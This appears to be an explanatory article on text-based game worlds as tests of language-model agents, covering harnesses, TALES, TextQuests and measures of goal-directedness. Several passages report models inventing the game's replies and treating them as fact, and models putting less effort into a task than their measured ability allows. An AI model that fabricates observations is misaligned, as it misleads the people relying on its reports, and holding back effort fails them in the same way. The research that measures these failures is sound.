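# Text-based simulated worlds as tests of goal-directed language-model agents

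## What a text world is and how a language model acts in one

A text world is a simulated place that a player perceives and acts on through written language. A program prints a description of the surroundings, the player types a command such as "open door", and the program works out and prints the consequences. The best-known text worlds are adventure games from the 1970s and 1980s, written for people to play. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used text worlds to test software. The player in these tests is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives.

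A text world can be set in a dungeon, in a company with simulated staff, or at a bargaining table. In *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, Jansen (2021) distinguishes text worlds from 3D simulators by how they appear to the player, in words rather than pixels. A world simulator keeps track of where everything is and computes what each command does. The simulator is usually ordinary code, but a language model can also do the job, a shift that Bai, Lei and colleagues trace in *From Masks to Worlds* (2025).

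### States, observations and rules

The world's state is the complete set of facts about it at a given moment, including those the player cannot see. An observation is the text that reaches the player. An action is what the player does, normally by typing a command, and transition rules determine how each action changes the state. Some changes earn a reward, a number such as points in a game. An episode is one run from the starting state to an ending or to a limit on the number of commands.

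Suppose a world has three rooms. The player starts in a kitchen, with a garden to the east and a cellar to the north behind a locked door. A silver coin lies in the cellar; taking it earns one point and ends the episode. The key is in a closed tin in the garden, next to a well.

| Command | True state afterwards | Text the agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | Player in kitchen; door locked; key in closed tin in garden; coin in cellar | You are in the kitchen. A door leads north. The garden is east. |
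| open door | No change | The door is locked. |
| go east | Player in garden | You are in the garden. There is a tin here, and a well. |
| open tin | Tin open | In the tin is a key. |
| take key | Player holds key | Taken. |
| put key in well | Key in well | You hear a splash. |
| go west | Player in kitchen; door locked; key in well | You are in the kitchen. A door leads north. The garden is east. |

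The last text is identical to the first, and it would also be identical if the agent had walked back with the key in hand. The same description therefore fits three states, which the agent can tell apart only from the record of earlier turns. The coin is eight commands away at the start, four with the key in hand, and unreachable with the key in the well.

The notation of TextWorld, a Microsoft Research toolkit that generates text games, shows most clearly why the well is fatal. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) represents a state as a collection of facts, and an action as a rule that removes some facts and adds others. To take an apple from a fridge, the player must be in the same room as the fridge, and the fridge must be open. The rule then removes "the apple is in the fridge" and adds "the apple is in the inventory". Dropping the key into the well likewise removes "the player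 holds the key" and adds "the key is in the well". No rule in the three-room world has "the key is in the well" as a condition, so no action can undo the drop.

Researchers call such a situation a dead state, and dead states are common in these games. Some simulators report them. In the cooking games of *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022), for example, the program immediately reports that the task has failed if the agent slices a carrot that the recipe says to chop. The three-room world reports only a splash, and an agent that doesn't realize the task is now impossible can spend the rest of the episode trying to open the cellar door.

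### The world as a decision process

Côté and colleagues write a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from reward). It has seven parts, $(S, T, A, \Omega, O, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$.
- $A$ is the set of words from which the agent composes its commands. The command at turn $t$ is $c_t$.
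- $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, c_t)$ is the probability that command $c_t$ turns state $s_t$ into state $s_{t+1}$. In the three-room world it is always 0 or 1. In some games, climbing up works three times in four and otherwise ends in a fall.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(o_t \mid s_t, c_{t-1})$ is the probability of receiving text $o_t$, given the state and the command just entered. $O$ decides how much of the state the agent gets to see.
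- $R$ assigns a reward $r_t$ to an action in a state: one point for taking the coin, nothing for anything else.
- $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten turns away is worth about 0.35 now.

The agent aims to maximise $E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, the expected discounted sum of rewards over the episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the command. "Partially observable" means that the agent is not given the present state and has to reconstruct it from everything it has read and done so far. Often it is not given $T$ or $R$ either.

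### One turn of the loop

A program called the harness connects the model to the world. When the agent returns to the kitchen with the key, the harness receives the kitchen description from the simulator, adds it to the end of a transcript, and sends the model the full transcript, which contains the instructions followed by every observation and command so far, in order. The instructions in *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 122 text games, are three sentences long. They tell the model to finish the game with the highest score, answer with a single short phrase, and try "help" when stuck. The transcript is formatted as a conversation, with observations as user messages and commands as the model's replies.

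The model returns some text, ideally "unlock door with key". The harness passes this to the game's parser, the component that matches typed words to actions. The parser finds the rule for unlocking, and the simulator checks that the player is in the kitchen and holds the key, and that the door is locked. All three conditions hold, so the simulator changes "locked" to "unlocked" and prints a line saying the door is unlocked. If the model had written "apply key", the parser might have rejected the verb as unrecognized, and the state would not have changed. The harness then records any reward, checks whether the episode has ended, and starts the next turn if it has not. TALES stops after 100 commands by default.

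The model keeps nothing between calls. Its only information about the tin or the well comes from the transcript, and that information can be lost if the harness cuts the transcript to save space.

### Typing, choosing and calling tools

In a parser game the player can type anything, but almost all commands fail. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a 700-word vocabulary allows 700⁴, or 240 billion, four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of these are grammatical commands that the parser can handle, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. The agent has fewer options to choose from if it fills in templates such as "put _ in _". With 200 templates of up to two blanks, there are about 98 million combinations.

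A more drastic way is to list the commands that currently work and let the agent pick. Jansen and Côté call this a "valid-action handicap". The list can reveal part of the solution. If "unlock door with key" appears on it, the agent need not work out what the key is for. Cui and colleagues measured the effect on ten cooking games with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It scored 18% with their bare instructions, between 28% and 32% with prompts in the style of other benchmarks, which include the command templates, and 39% with a list of currently possible commands. The result covers only one weak model on one family of games, but differences this large make scores from different set-ups hard to compare.

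Many tests outside games use tool calls. The model fills in a structured form, for instance a function named "unlock" with one field for the door and one for the key, and the harness executes it. Cui and colleagues prefer plain text because, with tool calls, a failure could come from either bad planning or mishandling the form. But their own results show that models can also fail at plain text for reasons that have little to do with planning. Several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often did not stop after one command when they played in plain text. They went on to invent the game's replies and further moves, and afterwards treated the inventions as fact. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses were of this kind, and the average score on matched runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues gave these models a tool for submitting each action. The later Claude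 Opus 5.5 plays in plain text without trouble.

### What a harness adds

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop.

The word "harness" has a looser and a stricter use. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; an interface to an environment; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works even if the model ignores instructions. De Macedo distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, which runs a system through a set of tasks and grades the outcome. In a text-world test, the same program often does both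 jobs. The bare loop of TALES, which mostly passes text back and forth, might not meet the third condition, but Cui and colleagues call it a harness, as would most people in the field.

Additions to the bare loop can greatly affect an agent's score. In the three-room world, a harness could keep a notebook with the line "key is in the well", draw a map, or summarise old turns when the transcript grows too long. Without these, the model would have to recover the same information by rereading its history. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Cui and colleagues keep their harness minimal so that others can measure how much a notebook or a planner adds.

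### Why researchers chose text

Using text mainly reduces the work of building a world. A new object needs a name and some rules, whereas a 3D world needs a model of its shape. Jansen notes that text worlds typically offer dozens of verbs and thousands of valid combinations, while 3D simulators tend to have a handful of commands. Early text simulators were not especially fast. Jansen and Côté timed TextWorld at 300 steps per second and Jericho, a toolkit for playing older adventure games, at one step per second, while a 3D household simulator managed 30. Their own rewrite exceeded a million steps per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Such speed greatly helped programs that learn by trial and error over billions of steps. A large language model gains much less because it is itself the slow part of the loop.

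Repeatability is probably more important now. In TextWorldExpress, a single random seed regenerates the same game exactly, so two agents can face identical conditions. The transcript also records everything the agent read and did. Cui and colleagues released 47,022 such transcripts. By replaying the commands through the simulator, they could recover the true state at every turn and automatically detect when an agent had reached for an object that was no longer there. Mistakes in a game also harm nobody, as Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas note in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2022).

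An agent in a text world also doesn't need vision, so it won't fail to open a door because it mistook the door for a cupboard in a blurry image. But text worlds leave out physical detail. The command "open door" works without the agent turning a handle, and Jansen lists limited transfer to real environments among the typical drawbacks.

### From Zork to NAIL

Text worlds grew out of interactive fiction. Will Crowther's *Colossal Cave Adventure* appeared in 1976 and *Zork*, a treasure hunt through an underground empire, in 1977. The company Infocom brought *Zork* to home computers in the 1980s. Its games ran on the Z-machine, a virtual computer that made them portable, and later authors adopted the same format. This shared format eventually let researchers connect one toolkit to dozens of games. Microsoft announced in *Preserving code that shaped generations* (2025) that the code of the first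 three *Zork* games is now public too.

In 2018, TextWorld made it possible to generate games with a chosen number of rooms and objects and a chosen solution length. It can build a game backwards from its ending. For example, the generator puts an apple in the player's hands, moves it into a fridge, closes the fridge, and makes that the starting state. Every game therefore has a solution, and the program can track a winning sequence of commands from wherever the player stands. It can also reward a command that shortens this sequence and penalise one that lengthens it.

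Jericho followed in 2019 and instead gave agents access to games written by people for human players. It reads the game's internal tree of objects and can save and restore the state. To find the commands that work at a given moment, it tries candidates one by one, checks whether each one changes the tree, and restores the saved state after each attempt.

Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019) built NAIL, the strongest general player of that period, largely from hand-written parts. One module examined every noun in a new room, another typed "take all", another tried verbs on objects, and another walked through the exits. The module that reported the highest "eagerness" took control at each point. A small classifier predicted from the game's reply whether a command had worked, and NAIL stored what it learned in a map of places and things. It chose among possible commands using a very simple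 language model, built from word sequences in web page titles, that ranked phrases by how common they were.

NAIL won the 2018 round of a contest that Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*. It played 20 unfamiliar games, with 1,000 commands in each, and collected 2.56% of the available points on average. An agent that picked at random from a short list of basic commands got 1.66%, and the other three entrants scored lower than the random agent. On 32 of Jericho's games, NAIL reached 4.9%, while a program that trained on each game separately and chose from a list of valid commands reached 10.7%.

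NAIL's design explains much of this. It had hand-written rules for the effects of common actions such as taking and dropping, but for anything unusual it recorded only whether the command seemed to succeed. It had no representation of a goal or a plan. In the three-room world, NAIL could well have found the key and tried it on the door, because "open door with key" is a common kind of phrase. But "put key in well" also fits one of its templates, and nothing in the system would have marked that command as a disaster. A modern language model has far more knowledge of what keys and wells are for, and of the old games themselves. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, in the bare TALES loop, was collecting about two-thirds of the points in Jericho's games within 500 commands.

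## What it means for an agent to be directed at a goal

GPT-6 Astra leaves about a third of the points in Jericho's games uncollected. Those points may be beyond its abilities, or it may have stopped looking too soon, and nobody can tell which from the score. Only the second would be a shortfall in goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent uses its abilities toward a given goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it almost identically, as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

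Capability, by contrast, is what an agent could do at its best. Task success is what it achieves, which also depends on effort and luck. Instruction following is broader than goal-directedness, because instructions usually contain more than a goal. The TALES prompt includes both a goal, to get the highest score, and a format rule, to answer in a single short phrase. An agent can follow the format rule while wandering aimlessly. An agent can also be goal-directed in this sense whether or not it has desires.

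Coherence needs more care. An agent that drops the key into the well in every episode behaves very consistently and never gets the coin. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent from inconsistent failure by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

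If the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.5 on every run has a squared error of 0.25, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that scores 0 on half its runs and 1 on the other half has an average squared error of 0.5, half of it variance, so its incoherence is 0.5. Both agents average 0.5, so if their abilities were equal, a measure of goal-directedness based on average scores would rate them equally. In tests of several 2025 models, Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

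### The intentional stance

Most attempts to measure goal-directedness go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how we predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

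In the three-room world, an observer who has watched the agent try the locked door and then pick up the key will expect it to go west and unlock the door. The observer can make this prediction without knowing anything about the model's billions of parameters. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

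Ascribing a goal to something has to give us predictions that we could not easily get otherwise. Without this requirement, even a lectern could count as a rational agent. We could say that it wants above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett objects that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit.

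Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of this idea. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including the party game Werewolf. For example, a model estimated how likely a player was to be the werewolf, and separately decided whether to vote that player out or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result supports treating strong models as having beliefs, at least in one-off decisions, but it does not cover goals pursued over many steps.

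### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. Given a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, they measure how much better they can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random.

The assumption has to allow for imperfect agents. For every level of success at $U$, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, this gives

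$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta E[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how rational the agent is. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best option. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the agent's real behaviour $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta} E_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

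Here $n_t$ is the number of options at turn $t$, so the last term is the accuracy of a random guess. This form applies when the agent sees the full state. The general definition also covers agents that see only part of it.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, sees which side has cheese, and moves toward it 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the best-fitting rationality parameter $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if each direction is assigned a 50% chance. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

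The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. If ten commands worked at every turn of the three-room world, an agent that took the shortest route to the coin could score up to $8 \log 10$, or about 18, so raw scores from different worlds aren't comparable. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. They warn against including the agent's own actions among the outcomes, because any agent that behaves predictably would then count as pursuing the goal of doing what it does. Calculating a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes would therefore reveal little. In a text world, the outcome should be something like who holds the coin.

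MEG does not separate effort from ability. The mouse that scores 0.19 might be indifferent to cheese one time in five, or it might always try to reach the cheese but have poor eyesight.

### Measuring how much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt and colleagues address that gap by measuring ability separately. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD}(\pi,c,R) = \frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*\in\Pi_c}E[R_{\pi_c^*}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

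$E[R_\pi]$ is the agent's average result, and $E[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of choosing at random. $\Pi_c$ is the set of all ways an agent with abilities $c$ could behave, so the maximum is what this agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The maximum is estimated by breaking each task into parts and testing each part alone. All the tasks take place in a text world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The command "measure a" returns the height of block a with a random error, typically about 10%, and the model may repeat the measurement any number of times.

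| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
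| Combined | Do the same, but measure the heights first | All of the above |

The estimate for information gathering starts with the errors a model makes when its only task is to estimate one block's height. A simulation adds errors of that size to the true heights in the tower task and picks the two blocks that appear tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations is the height that the model's measuring ability allows.

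Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The three possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm tall, so a random choice averages 16 cm. A weak agent measures badly even when measuring is its only job, so the simulation picks the 18 cm tower half the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise. A strong agent measures well enough that the simulation always picks the 18 cm tower. In the real task, however, the strong agent takes one hasty reading per block and builds the 18 cm tower three times in four and the 16 cm tower otherwise.

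| Agent | Random choice | What its abilities allow | What it builds | GD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 16 cm | 17 cm | 17 cm | (17 − 16) / (17 − 16) = 1 |
| Strong | 16 cm | 18 cm | 17.5 cm | (17.5 − 16) / (18 − 16) = 0.75 |

The strong agent builds taller towers on average, but only the weak one is fully goal-directed.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the world's replies, much as some Claude models later did in TALES. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was within the margin of error.

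The shortfall often came from too little measuring. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably take more readings, but built a suboptimal pair of towers without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is taller than any block in the simulated world. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had a different weakness. They were nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

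The full task's longer transcript was not the main cause of the drop. Models can do worse as their input grows, so Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured ability allowed.

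The eight models, all now long out of date, ranked in a similar order on each of the four tasks. This order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower after the program knocked it down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all of these tests involve stacking blocks, and the researchers say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

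A low GD also does not show where an agent went wrong. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists four possible errors: forming the wrong immediate goal, missing information about the situation, letting an obstacle distract from the larger goal, and failing to check the result. Gemini's hasty measuring would be an example of the second.

### Judging an agent by its own map

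An agent can also fail because it has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this when testing GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model moved one step at a time toward a goal square on a grid written as text. It could see the entire grid, so it did not need to explore or remember.

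The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on grids of 7 by 7 squares and 79% on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

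They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were imprecise, with about 70% of squares correct, but they usually put the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors may therefore have come from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a lack of direction toward the goal.

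That figure needs some caution because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly shifted map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

### Hard cases

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it gets the maximum score on both measures. Its MEG is 0.69 per decision because its choices are the best available for keeping the room at 20 degrees, and its GD is 1 because it does everything it is able to do. These scores are odd only if goal-directedness is supposed to measure sophistication. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, but notes that the same device could control the water level in a tank, so its "beliefs" are barely about temperature. If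 it could also recognise shivering people, shop around for fuel and infer from "Winnipeg in December" that it was somewhere cold, it would suit fewer other jobs, and it would be more natural to say it had beliefs about heat.

An agent that recites a memorised walkthrough of the three-room world also gets a perfect MEG score, because its commands are exactly those of an agent pursuing the coin. Moving the key would expose the difference, since a goal-directed agent would look elsewhere while the reciter would keep trying to take a key that isn't there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions under which the agent was observed, and suggest that changing those conditions could separate true goals from spurious ones. If the agent does badly at finding keys in unfamiliar houses but perfectly in this one, its GD will exceed 1, which Everitt and colleagues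 interpret as a sign that the tester has misjudged its abilities.

GD works well for an agent that gives up early, provided that it doesn't also give up during the ability tests. But giving up is reasonable once success is impossible, so persistence is informative only before then. Once the key is in the well, nothing the agent does can affect whether it gets the coin. The numerator and denominator of GD are then both zero, and MEG is zero however the agent behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that for a mouse in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.

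An agent that competently pursues some other goal will have a low GD, as will an aimless agent. MEG can distinguish the two if the tester includes that other goal among the candidates. But MEG gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs toward it, because both are equally predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on worse-than-random results would fix this.

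### Who decides what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem in their own experiments. They enlarged the goal area in a small grid from one square to four and measured agents that took the best route to it. MEG for the official goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour now counted as success. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

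*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the argument to the agent itself, since an observer could plausibly draw the agent's boundary in several places. For example, a notebook kept by the harness could count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to a perspective rather than to a system, and proposes looking for agency in how a system processes information. This objection is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone can identify a goal without making choices like where to draw the agent's boundary.

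Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone and have no use for beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still miss real patterns in human behavior. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what those movements have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is a matter of fact.

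In a text world, the designer also states the goal in the instructions, so there is a reasonably definite answer to how far an agent uses its abilities toward that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept such measures as practical tools if researchers are open about their assumptions. Even so, as Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be serving those goals quite well, so a low GD shows only that it didn't put its full ability into building the tower.

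### Who decides what the agent is able to do?

GD depends just as heavily on the ability tests, so an agent that is as careless in those tests as in the full task looks fully goal-directed. If the strong agent in the earlier example had been equally hasty when its only task was measuring, the result expected from its measured ability would have been only 17.5 cm, and its GD would have been 1.

Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that if this were false, the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, or transcript length would have explained the drop. Their results show that the models held back less on the small tasks, but the models may still have held back somewhat, so a GD near 1 is weaker evidence of full effort than it seems.

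A low GD can also be misleading if a model has every separate skill but doesn't see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

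## Dungeon and adventure worlds: exploring, remembering and planning

Some of the models Everitt and colleagues tested could do each part of a block-stacking task but still did badly on the full task. Combining skills is much harder in adventure games, because nobody tells the player which skill comes next, a typical game has dozens of rooms, and a mistake on turn 40 may not matter until turn 300.

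### What it takes to finish an adventure game

The player has to build a map from separate room descriptions. *Zork I* includes a maze of rooms that look alike, where going one way and then the opposite way often leads to a different room. As in the kitchen of the three-room world, one description fits several states, but here the problem affects many rooms. People usually get through the maze by dropping a different object in each room to mark it.

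The player also has to keep track of objects. An adventurer in *Zork* can carry only a limited amount, so the player has to leave things behind and remember where they are.

Many puzzles consist of steps that depend on one another. To operate the dam in *Zork I*, the player turns a bolt with a wrench. The bolt turns only if the dam's control panel is active, which depends on buttons in the maintenance room. A player who tries the bolt too early has to remember the unsolved problem at the dam while looking for the cause elsewhere.

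Plans also go wrong, often with little warning. People who play these games save frequently so that they can return to an earlier point.

### TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 Infocom games, including the three *Zork* games and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. These games can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands to finish. At every turn, the model receives the full history of the run, writes some brief reasoning and gives one command. It has no map, notebook or other tool, because Phan and colleagues wanted to measure the model rather than the program around it. The run ends when the model finishes the game or has given 500 commands.

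Each model plays with and without clues. In both cases the harness supplies the text of the leaflets and other objects that came in the game's box, since some puzzles are unsolvable without them. In the runs with clues, it adds the complete text of InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets. These answer questions about particular puzzles with increasingly explicit hints, rather than giving a walkthrough, and some of the hints are cryptic. The first hint about an umbrella in *Wishbringer* is "It might come in handy if it rains." The agent still has to work out which hints apply to its situation and when.

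The harness also saves the game after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier turn by typing "restore" and the turn's number. After 500 commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had each progressed more than 10 percentage points further with this feature than without it, while the weaker Grok 3 mini gained about 6. The stronger models may have gained more because restoring helps only an agent that notices something has gone wrong.

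Phan and colleagues did not use the games' own points. Infocom's designers often gave points for exploring, or to make a game worth replaying, and *The Witness* has as many as 30 possible endings. TextQuests instead marks the puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish each game, and scores the agent by the share it completes:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{g=1}^{25} P_g, \qquad P_g = 100 \times \max_t \frac{\text{checkpoints complete at turn } t}{\text{checkpoints in game } g}$$

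Because the formula takes the highest share at any turn $t$, an agent doesn't lose score by going back to try another approach. Suppose the three-room world had checkpoints for taking the key, unlocking the door and taking the coin. An agent that took the key and then threw it in the well would score 33%, the same as an agent carrying the key back to the door. Progress therefore measures how far an agent got, but not whether it could still have won.

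In August 2025, the scores were as follows:

| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games finished with clues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

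No model finished a single game without clues, and more time would have made little difference. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue to 800 commands without clues, it reached 41.2%. It was mostly stuck after the first 500 commands, when its average gain fell from 7.6 points per hundred commands to about 1.1.

The clues nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what each puzzle required. But even with all the official hints, GPT-5 failed to finish 20 of the 25 games, so carrying out a solution was also hard. These two abilities don't always go together. Without clues, Grok 3 mini got further than GPT-5 mini, but it fell well behind when both had them. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing from the hint booklets, perhaps because a weak model cannot find the right hint in such a long text or apply it at the right time.

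### How the 2025 models got lost

Phan and colleagues read through the runs to see what had gone wrong. The transcripts could exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and as they grew, the models made more errors in recalling what they had done. Some wrongly recalled picking up an object. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room.

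The models also went round in circles, and became more likely to repeat earlier commands than to form a new plan. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up, all of which were still in the transcript. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a shorter account of the same test, adds that every leading model struggled in the *Zork I* maze.

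The harness never cut the transcript, so the models had all the relevant lines in their input in these cases. They failed to find those lines or to turn them into a picture of the world. The autosave feature may have added to the confusion. After a restore, the transcript still contains the turns the agent has undone, so a model that finds "Taken" in its history has to work out whether it still holds the object.

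Longer reasoning before each command generally helped, but with diminishing returns. Phan and colleagues point out that many commands, such as walking down a known corridor, need hardly any thought, so a good player would reason at length only about the puzzles.

All these scores are more than a year old. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the TextQuests team works, now runs the test on new models. It averages the result with scores for coding, systems administration, and expert and abstract reasoning in the text index on its public dashboard. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led this index in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 came second. TextQuests also counts harmful actions, which the dashboard includes in a separate risk index.

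### Games written by programs and games written by people

TALES, the collection from Cui and colleagues, includes both synthetic games and games written for human players, which allows a comparison that TextQuests does not. The synthetic games include cooking from a recipe, household chores and simple science experiments. They usually state the goal and reuse a small set of rules, so what an agent learns in one kitchen applies in most others. Adventure game writers, by contrast, want to surprise the player, and newcomers to *Zork* have to work out for themselves that the treasures belong in a trophy case.

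In spring 2025, the best models did well on the synthetic games but collected less than 15% of the points in the human-written ones, which come from Jericho. The hand-built agent NAIL had scored 4.9% on a smaller selection in 2019. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra collected two-thirds of the points. Some of this improvement comes from longer runs, because Astra had 500 commands and the 2025 models had 100, too few to finish many of these games. But GPT-5 stalled in TextQuests with 500 commands, so longer runs alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

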